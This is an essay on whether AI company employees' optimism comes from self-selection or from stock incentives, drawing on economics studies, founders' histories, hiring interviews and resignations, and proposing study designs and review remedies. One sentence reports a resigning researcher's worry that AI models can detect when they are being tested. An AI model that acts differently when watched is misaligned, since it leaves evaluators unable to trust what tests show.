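*Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) used similar records from the University of Washington to separate economics majors from students who took economics classes but majored in something else. When students registered for classes, the university asked if they would give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now, which lobbied for lower fees and more financial aid.

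*The Dismal Education* (Bauman 2011) reports that, among the 8,743 students, about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a typical quarter, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. In the same comparison, 10% of economics majors and almost 15% of the others gave to the tuition group. Taking economics classes had no significant effect on later giving by economics majors, but it reduced giving by the other students.

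Bauman suggests that university economics courses did not make the majors less generous because they already were, either from studying economics at school or because they had always been that way. Similarly, Ruth was already optimistic when she joined the AI company. A researcher who followed only people like her might conclude that the job had no effect on beliefs.

However, the students who took economics without majoring in it had still chosen to take it. Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) point out in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus* that these students may have been unusually open to its ideas. The classes might not have had the same effect on students who avoided them.

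A student may also give less because they have decided that the cause is a bad one, not because they are selfish. Bauman and Rose accept this possibility for WashPIRG. In a passage that Bauman quotes in *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here*, they write that economics training could reduce some donations because students become "more educated". They find this less plausible for the tuition group, since all students stood to gain from lower fees.

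### Shorter lessons and better controls

Random assignment separates the effect of studying economics from differences in who chooses to study it. Ifcher and Zarghamee randomly assigned 276 students at Santa Clara University to one of three short lessons and had them play four games for money before and after the lesson. One lesson explained that economists assume people are self-interested and try to maximize their payments. It made students play more selfishly in three of the four games.

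Students who had already studied economics were more selfish to begin with, but the lesson affected them at least as strongly as it affected other students. This counts against the idea that economics majors are already too selfish for a lesson to change them. But the lesson was headed "How to play games such as those you just played", and students played the same games again right afterwards. Some may have taken it as advice on how to win, in which case the result tells us little about how they would behave a month later.

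Girardi, Mamunuru, Halliday and Bowles studied a whole semester instead. They surveyed students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst before and after four intermediate microeconomics courses, and used a nutrition course as a control. In *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, Girardi (2024) reports that 207 of the 295 students enrolled completed both surveys, which included games for real money. The researchers estimated the effect of economics as

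(change among economics students) − (change among nutrition students)

Suppose economics students gave away 46% of their money at the start of their course and 43% at the end, while nutrition students went from 50% to 47%. Giving fell by 3 points in both groups, so the estimated effect of studying economics is zero. The 4-point gap at the start is a difference between the people who took the two courses.

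The actual results looked much like this. Economics students began far more favourable to markets, slightly more right-wing and slightly less generous than nutrition students, but the two groups then changed by about the same amount. The one possible exception was that economics students became less opposed to a strict limit on immigration. *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019), an earlier analysis of 202 students, estimated this effect at 0.33 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.13. If the other estimates were about as precise, the researchers could easily have missed an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation.

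The first survey also didn't truly measure students before they entered economics, because students on an intermediate course have normally taken an introductory one. Any effect of that earlier course would look like a difference they had brought with them. Girardi and his co-authors acknowledge that economics might have its main effect at the introductory level. The blog post *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (2023) adds that the Amherst economics department is known to be unorthodox, so it may attract unusual students and teach even standard courses in an unusual way.

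The evidence for sorting has held up as study designs improved. John Carter and Michael Irons found in 1991 that students were already different when they began economics, according to Bauman's review *Are economists selfish?*. The studies at Zurich, Washington and Amherst also found early differences. The evidence for training is less consistent. It comes from answers to hypothetical questions, games played minutes after a lesson, and the donations of students who never majored in economics. Training could still have a modest effect on economics majors.

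### Honest and dishonest officials

Research on public officials shows that the same kind of job can attract opposite kinds of people. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) had students in India roll dice in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. Nobody can prove that a particular student lied, but very high totals are suspicious. An honest person's total over 40 rolls will average 140 and exceed 170 only about once in 400 attempts.

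Students who appeared to cheat on a dice task were more likely to want government jobs. Among working civil servants, cheating on the same task predicted corrupt behaviour on the job. Students' stated attitudes to corruption did not reliably predict which jobs they wanted, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the pattern.

In Denmark, the least corrupt country in the world by some rankings, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues found the reverse in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019). Honest students tended to choose public service, while dishonest ones cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. Both teams tested students before their careers began, so the jobs could not have made them honest or dishonest. But students don't always get the jobs they want, and employers' choices about whom to hire could strengthen or weaken the pattern.

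A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a private job is worth 100 to everyone and a government job pays 80. A dishonest official can also collect 40 in bribes, but only if the service is corrupt. Honest people value serving the public at 30 in a clean service but only 10 in a corrupt one.

| Value of the government job | Clean service | Corrupt service |
|---|---|---|
| To an honest person | 110 | 90 |
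| To a dishonest person | 80 | 120 |

Honest people join the clean service and dishonest people join the corrupt one. Suppose the government then raises its pay from 80 to 105. The job in the clean service becomes worth 105 to dishonest people, so they start applying and the service becomes less honest. In the corrupt service, the job becomes worth 115 to honest people, so they start applying and that service becomes more honest.

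The American Economic Association's *You can't buy honesty* (2019) suggests that Denmark's relatively low public salaries may help keep its officials honest. This resembles the threshold model, in which higher salaries diluted optimism. But the Indian result suggests that low pay may not always select idealists, because a job may offer other rewards that appeal to the wrong people.

An AI company's reputation could similarly affect who applies. A company known for caution may attract people who worry about AI, then attract different people once it is better known for making its employees rich. Researchers therefore should not assume that sorting works the same way at every AI company, or that early employees resemble recent ones.

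### Reminding bankers of their job

*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested 128 employees of a large international bank. Some answered questions about their work, to remind them that they were bankers, while the rest answered questions about everyday matters such as watching television. Each then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing that each winning toss could earn them $20.

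Honest reports would have averaged about 50% wins. Employees who had thought about their work reported winning 58.2% of their tosses, and those who had not reported winning 51.6%. If people lied only by reporting losses as wins, the first group misreported about 16% of its losing tosses (8.2/50) and the second about 3% (1.6/50).

The researchers assigned the reminder at random, so sorting cannot explain the difference between the groups. Employees who got no reminder reported almost honestly, which also suggests that the bank had not simply hired dishonest people. But the experiment does not show where the employees had learned to associate banking with cheating. They may have learned it at work or arrived with an idea of how bankers behave. To find out, researchers would have to run the same test on people about to start their first banking job.

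The result may also not apply to banks in general. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) reports similar tests with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, in which reminders of work did not make them significantly more dishonest. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with little to hide may be more willing to take part in such research. If so, the banks in the later study selected themselves into it, much as their employees may have selected themselves into banking. But the original result came from only one bank, which could also have been unusual.

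Context also affects people outside banking. *Large Effects of Small Cues*, by Snir, Levi and colleagues, reports three survey experiments with economics students and others in the United States and Israel, in which changing how participants perceived the situation could change their decisions. AI employees' answers may therefore depend on where they are surveyed. An engineer might answer more like an employee when filling in a survey at work, on the company's system, than at home.

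### Values and forecasts

Most of these studies measured generosity or honesty, which are values, whereas optimism about AI is a forecast. Sorting by values may last longer than sorting by forecasts, because events can prove a forecast wrong but can't show that a person should have valued money less. A selfish student also isn't necessarily optimistic, so the size of the effects in these studies is weak evidence of how large they would be at an AI company.

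A player may defect out of selfishness or because they expect the other player to defect. Frank and colleagues tried to separate these motives by asking students what they would do if they knew that their partner would cooperate. Of 31 students in an advanced economics class, 58% said they would still defect, compared with 34% of students from other subjects. Pessimism about other people could not explain this gap, since all the students were asked to assume that their partner would cooperate.

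Girardi and his co-authors measured students' expectations of other people's generosity directly, by paying them for accurate guesses. A semester of economics had little or no effect on these guesses. This finding is closer to the question about AI because it concerns what students believe about the world rather than what they want for themselves.

Political opinions are closer still, since they mix values with beliefs about what works. *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?* (Baum, Endara and Paulson, 2026) found that students tended to choose instructors who shared their politics. To separate this from the instructors' influence, the researchers used differences in when each instructor taught a course, which students could not easily control. The instructors' partisanship had no effect on the students'. Students became more liberal during college whatever their major. A researcher who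 followed only sociology students might have mistaken this change for an effect of sociology.

None of these students stood to earn money if what they learned turned out to be true. The studies may help show how teaching and colleagues influence people at an AI company, but they cannot show how owning stock influences them. A large stake in a company's success could have a large effect on its staff even if a semester of lectures has little effect on students.

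### Mortgage bankers who bought houses

One study of bankers does concern forecasts, and its subjects had a great deal of money at stake. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, who lost heavily when house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying. The bankers who assembled these securities may have known a crash was coming and carried on because their bonuses rewarded sales, or they may have believed the housing market was sound.

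*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) compared the personal home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities with those of stock analysts and of lawyers who did not work in property. On average, the managers neither sold their homes before the crash nor became more cautious about buying. Some groups bought particularly aggressively during the boom.

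These purchases are better evidence of what the managers believed than anything they said, because the managers were risking their own money. A manager who expected prices to fall by 30% would have expected to lose $300,000 by keeping a $1 million house. He could have sold his home while still praising the housing market to clients, but the typical manager did not.

Someone who expects house prices to fall may still keep their home because their children like their school, so failing to sell is weaker evidence of optimism than buying a second home. Large bonuses could also have led managers to buy more property whatever they thought of the market. Comparing them with analysts and lawyers, who were also well paid, reduces this problem but does not remove it if the managers' incomes rose faster during the boom.

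The purchases suggest that the managers were sincere, but don't show why they were confident. The managers may have been confident about housing before they went into mortgage finance, or their bonuses, years of rising prices or hopeful colleagues may have made them so once they were there. To distinguish these explanations, Cheng and colleagues would have needed to know what the managers thought of the housing market before they entered the business, but property records reveal little about people who were still renting then.

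## Which explanation does the evidence from AI companies favour?

The evidence from AI companies favours sorting, at least as the reason builders expect AI to advance quickly. At least one founder seems to have believed this years before he had a company, and he looked for staff who could take it seriously. There is good evidence that stock makes it costly for employees to criticise their employer or leave, but hardly any that it changes what they believe about AI. That may be because nobody has questioned the same people before they joined and after they received stock.

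### What founders believed before they had companies

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010. The next year he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had first made this forecast more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and that he had not changed it. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university in 2003 to study AI.

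This looks like a clear case of self-selection, because Legg's belief led him into the field and didn't change after he had a company. The earliest date for the belief relies on his memory, since he gave the 2011 estimate after founding DeepMind. But he wrote a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence" before that, so he was clearly already taking the idea seriously.

Legg's optimism about outcomes is harder to date. In 2023 he estimated a 70% chance that he and others would work out by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as its creators intend. By then he had spent 13 years at DeepMind, so we would need an estimate from before 2010 to tell whether his stake had raised the figure.

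Sam Altman was a pessimist about outcomes before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Earlier that year he blogged that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and that governments should regulate it. He thought it was probably still some way off, but found it hard to say with confidence whether it would take ten years or a hundred. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) records that he told a conference that June that AI would probably end the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He may have been joking, but the remark combines optimism about companies with pessimism about outcomes.

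Altman had a stake in AI even then. He ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and had recently put money into a company working on AI safety. But his stake was much smaller than it later became, and he was still willing to warn of extinction in 2023, when he signed the AI leaders' joint statement.

Two famous founders are a poor sample. Other people must have shared Legg's forecast in 2003 or Altman's fears in 2015 but gone into medicine or law, and nobody has collected what they wrote.

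### Whom the companies hired

Legg also screened job applicants for belief by talking to them about how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, to "see how they react to it". Many found the idea "completely bonkers". He wanted people comfortable thinking beyond current technology, who are not necessarily optimists. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said talking to him had made her worry about her children's future.

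Investors' beliefs mattered too. The writer Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that DeepMind nearly ran out of money because venture capitalists would not back scientists with no business plan. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund then invested because he personally believed that AGI was possible. In the threshold model, a job at such a precarious company would appeal mainly to believers, and their share of the staff would fall as the company succeeded. By 2023 a group that Legg had started for staff interested in AGI had about 600 members, roughly a quarter of the company. Some staff outside the group may have expected AGI just as soon.

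The interviews by Field and colleagues in August and September 2025 are the best evidence that this kind of sorting is common. Their 25 participants included seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Most of the current employees saw a fairly clear path to AI that can do AI research, while the academics were divided. Company staff mentioned the "deep believers" arriving from academia.

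However, these staff were describing other people, and nobody counted the believers or asked them what they had thought as students. The researchers found ten of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts, which could have produced a group with similar views, although they asked for people who would disagree. One employee mentioned colleagues who are "not believers in AGI", so belief is evidently not a condition of employment.

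### Anthropic's question about money

Anthropic screens applicants for their motives. Mills reported in August 2026 that every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

Accounts of the question differ. Some applicants remembered a more general one about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions, not a full script. Two former employees said the interview had not always included the question about stock, although anonymous posts on the workplace site Blind suggest that candidates were asked it in 2025. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said the company has held culture interviews since its first day.

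If candidates answer honestly, the question should favour people who care less about money and whose beliefs are presumably less influenced by pay. But candidates can easily guess which answer Anthropic prefers. One wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Some applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching, so the question may also favour people who have practised sounding indifferent to money.

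The question also does not distinguish optimists from pessimists, since either might give up a fortune to stop a dangerous project. It is therefore good evidence that Anthropic tries to select its staff, but weak evidence that it selects optimists.

According to one of Mills's sources, Dario Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. The threshold model predicts this problem when pay rises. Fore's *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had just over 2,500 employees, was offering some software engineers base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 and hoped to go public at a value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

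### Wanting a stake in the future

Sun's own interviews show that people join AI companies for many different reasons. She spoke off the record with researchers at frontier companies, including friends, acquaintances and strangers, for about an hour each, and asked what they expected from AI. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all had no idea. Most expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years.

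Sun asked why they were building AI anyway. The most common answer was that it would eventually cure diseases and make everyone richer, which would justify the disruption. Others thought that someone was bound to build it, so they might as well take part and try to make it safer. Some also wanted to make money while they could. A few people in the wider AI world did not much mind whether humans stayed in charge, though she thought this view was rare inside the companies.

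The wish for money is especially important here because it can reverse cause and effect. Sun talked to many young workers who took jobs at AI companies because they feared being stuck in a "permanent underclass" once AI made their labour worthless. They wanted stock because they already believed AI would soon be very powerful. A survey could then find that the employees with the most stock expected the fastest progress, even if the stock had not changed anyone's mind. These employees would also be gloomy about what AI will do to most people.

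Sun gave no counts, and people may have told a friend what they thought would sound interesting. She also acknowledged that talk of a permanent underclass is partly a joke. But some people have acted on such fears. A friend of hers at Berkeley said that about half of the doctoral students in her cohort had decided to finish early to work at AI companies. Sun's interviews, like those by Field and colleagues, suggest that many builders formed their expectations about how fast AI will progress before they received stock.

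### The price of criticism

Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison (2024) quotes, had seen the agreement, which also forbade them to admit that it existed.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The company told former employees they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise OpenAI, unless the promise had been mutual, NBC Los Angeles reported.

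Terms like these affect what people say, which can make a workforce look more hopeful than it is. Suppose that 100 people leave a company and 40 of them think it is reckless. If 30 of those 40 sign the agreement to keep their stock, the public will hear from only ten critics, even though the stock has not changed anyone's opinion.

Paying people to keep quiet could even help them hold on to their private doubts, as the $20 payment did in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. Someone who stays silent to keep $2 million has less need to decide that the company was right.

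Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, resigned two years later and refused to sign. According to TIME, he put about $2 million of equity at risk, which he roughly estimated was at least 85% of his family's wealth. He and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed a letter arguing that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight.

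Mills reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested. He had not seen the company compromise on safety, but feared that competition would force it to. He was also troubled that AI models can now detect when someone is testing them. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that Coxon also complained that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence because it believed it was the only responsible company.

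### What a resignation can show

Coxon's resignation showed that he was worried and that leaving mattered more to him than the stock. It is evidence that some dissenters leave AI companies and give up money to do so. But it doesn't show that his beliefs changed, because he may have been just as worried on his first day. It also doesn't show whether stock made his former colleagues more hopeful.

That price affects how many people leave. Suppose three employees each have $500,000 of unvested stock. All three think their work is dangerous and would give up at most $300,000, $700,000 and $2 million, respectively, to leave it. The last two resign. If the stock had been worth $1 million each, only the last would have resigned. Newspapers would then report one departure instead of two, and readers might conclude that the staff had become more confident, when the company had just kept another worried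 employee.

The money people would lose by leaving can also affect when they leave. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably already owned their stock. An engineer who loses faith in her company in January may well wait to resign until her stock vests in July, and anyone who used her resignation to date her change of mind would be off by six months.

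What people say after resigning may also differ from what they thought before. Someone who has given up a fortune on principle has a motive to feel sure that the principle was sound, much as Cooper's business owners had a motive to feel sure of success. Coxon and Kokotajlo may have become more pessimistic after they left because of what leaving cost them.

Attrition probably has little effect on average optimism at a large company. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Suppose that 30 of a company's 1,000 employees work on long-term risks and put the chance of a good outcome at 50%, while everyone else puts it at 80%. If half of the 30 leave, the company's average estimate rises only from 79.1% to 79.5%. The departures matter more for the company's decisions,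 because it has lost half of the people whose job was to think about these risks.

### Do people with stock become more hopeful?

Andrew Ho's case shows that owning stock does not always make people optimistic about their company. He left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of stock that he could not sell until some time after the company went public. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I’m just stuck’* that within a day Ho was telling former colleagues that the frontier companies were overvalued and that they should sell if they could. He thought OpenAI's value could plausibly fall by half but was unlikely to double.

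According to the optimism formula, stock that can't be sold should distort beliefs the most, and this stock made up a large part of Ho's wealth. But he also had a new stake in a company he was starting, which would sell the frontier companies data for tasks whose results are hard to check. He thinks AI systems are poor at those tasks. That opinion may have led him to start the business, or the business may have strengthened the opinion. Ho suspected that most of his former colleagues avoided thinking about whether their stock was overvalued. That would fit the theory of motivated reasoning well, but he was guessing.

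One Anthropic employee argued in an online discussion that their stock in the company hardly affects their judgement. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity and expected to give away most of the rest. They accepted that pledged money still creates bias, because the charities lose if the company does badly. But colleagues had pledged far larger sums to similar causes, so even without any shares the employee would have had almost as strong an altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. They thought their friends, colleagues and secure, prestigious job distorted their views much more than the stock did.

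The employee also could not recall ever thinking about their stock when arguing for something that would cost Anthropic money. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and Kunda's research supports this. The argument about charity is stronger. If staff share an altruistic stake in the company, those with little stock may be as biased as those with a lot, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the bias.

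The best evidence against a simple pay effect is that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI grew more worried as Anthropic prepared to go public at up to $2 trillion. If owning valuable stock made people feel safe, they should have become calmer.

Pay could still have a weaker effect. Employees may have grown more alarmed because the models became more worrying, but less alarmed than they would have been without their stock. Valuable stock also discourages worried people from resigning, as in the example of the three employees, so average alarm could rise partly because fewer of them left.

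### Watching AI improve

Builders say they are optimistic because they have watched AI improve faster than sceptics expected, and the same explanation may apply to some outsiders who changed their minds. Legg recalls that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, used to think his forecast was crazy. In 2023 both abruptly revised their views and predicted human-level AI within 5 to 20 years. They did so "with great trepidation", in TIME's words, so they had become more optimistic about the speed of progress but not about its outcomes.

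But experience does not lead everyone to the same view. Ho had seen OpenAI's work from the inside and still doubted that AI would soon improve itself, because he thought it lacked "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and recognise important results. The former employees Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views on how clear the path was, while most current employees thought it was clear. Sceptics may be more likely to leave, or people may become more sceptical after leaving. With only four former employees, the difference could also be due to chance.

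Company culture may also matter. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there did not think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was possible, and that Chinese AI companies mostly wanted to make money from applications. If this is right, having a commercial interest in AI is not enough to make people expect explosive progress. But this is one person's impression of a whole country, and it does not show how much stock Chinese researchers own.

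### Pessimists sort themselves too

People who warn about AI also choose their work and the people they spend time with. Someone who thinks AI is harmless is unlikely to spend a career trying to make it safe, or to attend a talk about how it will kill everyone.

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave such a talk at Harvard, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

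Before Soares spoke, these people put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. Self-selection probably explains much of this difference, although the Harvard survey asked people to assume that AI companies would face few restrictions, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

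Afterwards the average was 56.9%. The change depended on how much people already knew about the arguments.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | −4 points |

None of the experts became more worried, and two became less so, which could easily be chance. The pattern among the others is what we would expect if people were learning from the arguments, since those who already knew the arguments well had less to learn. But some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they left because they were unconvinced, the average change is too high. There was also no comparison group that answered the questions twice without hearing the talk.

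Pessimists can have a stake in their beliefs too. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI, and he was helping to measure the effect of his own talk. A critic who came to think that AI was safe might have to give up a job, a readership and many friends. A safety researcher at an AI company could have conflicting incentives, with stock that gains value if the company does well and a career that depends on concern about AI. Having a stake in a belief doesn't show that either critics or builders are wrong.

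Social pressure can also work against pessimists. Sun said that among start-ups and investors in Silicon Valley, "doomer" has become an insult that discourages young people from working on safety. She thought it had less force at the AI companies, where many people hold such views themselves.

### The missing study

AI companies have no equivalent of the British household survey, which questioned people before and after they became self-employed. Existing surveys of AI experts can't replace it. Researchers ran one in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, but only 45 of the 740 people who answered the second time had also answered the first, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

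The companies could easily collect much of the information. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* already asks employees for their names and when they started work. It also asks them to estimate how much they used AI 12 months earlier, but relying on recall would be a poor way to study beliefs, because memories like Karim's are unreliable.

A better study would begin when people apply, before they know whether they will get an offer. Researchers would ask applicants separately about the speed of AI progress, its outcomes, the company's prospects and the difference they expect to make. The researchers would have to be independent of the company and keep the answers from it, or applicants would say whatever they thought would get them hired. The researchers would then question everyone again after six months, one year and two years, including people who did not get an offer, declined one or later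 left.

| Comparison | What it would measure | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants and similar engineers who never applied | Self-selection | Applicants may exaggerate their enthusiasm |
| Applicants with and without offers | Screening | The company may choose on skill, and skilled people may have different views |
| Those who accept and those who decline | Self-selection after an offer | People may decline because of pay or family |
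| Change among those who join, minus change among those who decline | Effect of joining | Those who decline may join a rival, or might have changed differently anyway |
| Employees who stay and those who leave | Attrition | Leavers may stop answering or feel unable to speak freely |
| Change among employees with large stock gains, minus change among those with small gains | Pay effect | Hiring date, wealth and departures |

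The people who decline offers are essential as a comparison group, because their answers would show how much opinions had changed for reasons other than joining. Nutrition students filled this role in Girardi's study of economics courses.

The researchers could isolate the effect of pay by using changes in the company's valuation. Suppose the company promises every new engineer $400,000 of stock. An engineer who joins in March, when a share costs $100, gets 4,000 shares. One who joins in May, after the price has doubled, gets 2,000. If the price later reaches $300, their stock will be worth $1.2 million and $600,000. The two engineers do similar work and see the same news about the company, so neither the work nor the news should explain a later difference in their beliefs.

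But the rise in price might attract new applicants who care more about money, so the researchers should compare only people who applied before the new valuation became public. They should also question both engineers after the same length of time in the job, because two extra months might matter when someone is new. And they would have to keep following people who resign. An engineer with $1.2 million of stock is more likely to stay despite her doubts than one with $600,000, so leaving out those who resign could make the group with more stock look too pessimistic.

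Wealth is harder to account for, because becoming a millionaire might make anyone feel better about the future, even if the money came from a lottery. Employees who have sold their stock would be a useful comparison because they are still rich but no longer have a stake, although pessimists are more likely to sell, as Ho urged his colleagues to do. A better comparison would be between employees whom the company's rules allowed to sell, whether or not they did, and those who narrowly missed qualifying.

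Employees with large gains might also influence colleagues with small ones, which would shrink the difference between their views. The study would miss any bias that everyone at the company shares, such as hopes for what their colleagues' donations will achieve. Some people might give guarded answers, though the researchers could reduce this by promising confidentiality and paying for accurate forecasts of events in the near future.

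### How many people would it take?

Suppose that the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points in the estimated chance of a good outcome, and that people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The number of people they need in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² ≈ 390

The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size.

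The study needs far fewer people if the researchers also question them before they join. If people's first answers have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, the first answers account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the later ones. The researchers can adjust for that variation, so they need only 51% as many people, or about 200 per group.

One large company might be able to provide enough participants. Anthropic had more than 600 open jobs in November 2026, according to Fore. If it filled 600 and 70% of the new employees answered both surveys, there would be 420 participants, enough for two groups of 210 with different stock gains. The groups' gains would have to differ a lot, because an extra $10,000 probably wouldn't move an engineer's beliefs by 5 points.

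If one offer in five were declined, filling 600 jobs would leave 150 people who had declined, of whom perhaps 105 would answer both times. Comparing them with the 420 joiners who would also answer both times could reliably detect a difference of about 5.5 points.

Detecting a smaller effect, such as a 2-point difference, would take about 1,250 people per group even with the earlier answers, or about 2,500 in all, which is nearly everyone who works at Anthropic.

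## Why do the two explanations call for different remedies?

An AI company that wants a more balanced view of its own risks has to act without the missing study. But a remedy for sorting may do nothing about a pay effect, and vice versa. Ruth put the chance of a good outcome at 80% before she had any stock, so taking the stock away would leave her estimate unchanged. If stock raised Karim's estimate from 60% to 80%, the company could replace him with someone whose estimate is 60%, but the newcomer would get stock too and might soon reach 80%.

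### Adding people who chose otherwise

If self-selection is the main cause, the company has too few people who looked at the same technology and decided not to build it. It can bring some of them in as reviewers, but how much they help depends on what power they have.

Suppose a panel of five reviewers votes on whether to release a model. The release would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and each reviewer's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Outsiders' errors average zero, but staff, who joined because they were optimists, overrate the release by 1 on average. An outsider will vote for the release 16% of the time and a staff member 50% of the time.

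| Panel | Chance of approving the harmful release |
|---|---|
| Five insiders | 50% |
| Four insiders and one outsider | 37% |
| Two insiders and three outsiders | 14% |
| Four insiders and one outsider with a veto | 11% |
| Five outsiders | 3% |

One outsider with a veto does slightly more good than three with ordinary votes. But the veto would also stop 16% of releases with a true value of 1, nearly all of which the insiders would have approved.

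The example assumes that the outsiders are unbiased. People who turned down an AI job because the technology frightened them are a selected group too. If they underrated releases by 1 on average, their veto would stop half of the good ones. A company would do better with reviewers who stayed out for various reasons, including some who never considered joining.

Hiring sceptics as employees is harder, since few of them apply. The company may have to approach them and pay them well, because the mission won't attract them. It then has to keep them, perhaps by giving them work in which doubt is useful, such as looking for flaws in the argument that a model is safe.

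### The principle of conformity

Even well-chosen staff cannot prevent the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several groups goes ahead with a harmful project. The curse arises because the group with the highest estimate of the project's value can act alone, so Bostrom and colleagues propose changing how groups act on their estimates. Under their principle of conformity, anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough that such projects no longer go ahead too often. Anyone who could block a project alone should likewise become less willing to block it.

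Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply. The groups can share their evidence and try to agree. If they can't, each can lower its estimate to allow for being the most optimistic. Or each can keep its opinion but let an agreed procedure decide what happens, an approach the paper summarizes as "comply in action, defy in thought".

Even a simple procedure can help. One proposed rule is to let the tallest person decide. Height has nothing to do with optimism, so the decision no longer automatically goes to the most enthusiastic person. With five groups and a project worth −1, this lowers the chance of going ahead from 58% to 16%. A majority vote lowers it to 3%. Requiring all five to agree would reduce the chance to almost zero, but would also stop 58% of projects worth 1.

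In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they broadly agreed on guidelines. AI companies could make a similar agreement about a risky kind of training. National laws would help less, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, because the most optimistic country could still allow what the others forbid.

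The online post *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the unilateralist's curse depends on what the agents are like, and that people are wrong to treat it as a flaw in all collective action. Agents who fully allowed for their own fallibility would need no outside rule. But AI company leaders who have spent years betting on their own judgement are unlikely to lower their estimates by the right amount.

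### Changing the stake or its timing

If pay is the main cause, bringing in new people helps only briefly. Suppose the unbiased outsider joins the panel permanently, receives stock, and each year closes half of the remaining gap between her view and the staff's. The chance that she approves the harmful release rises from 16% to 31% after one year and 40% after two. A panel of five people who all own stock also offers little protection, because owning it biases them all in the same direction.

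The company could instead stop people with a stake from deciding. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how American heart associations write medical guidelines. A panelist with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on related recommendations. In the same way, an engineer who owns company stock could explain a model's test results to a release panel and leave the vote to others.

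If employees who hold stock can't vote, a company that gives everyone stock may have nobody left to vote. The people who judge safety would therefore need fixed pay that doesn't depend on the share price or on whether a release goes ahead. The manager whose launch they might delay should have no say in their promotion.

Changing the timing may be easier. In the bargaining and commission experiments, people were less biased if they judged the evidence before learning what they stood to gain. Employees already know that they own stock, but they need not know which answer will make it more valuable. A company could show reviewers test results from several models, its own and its competitors', without saying which model is which. Before running the tests, it could also write down which results would stop a release.

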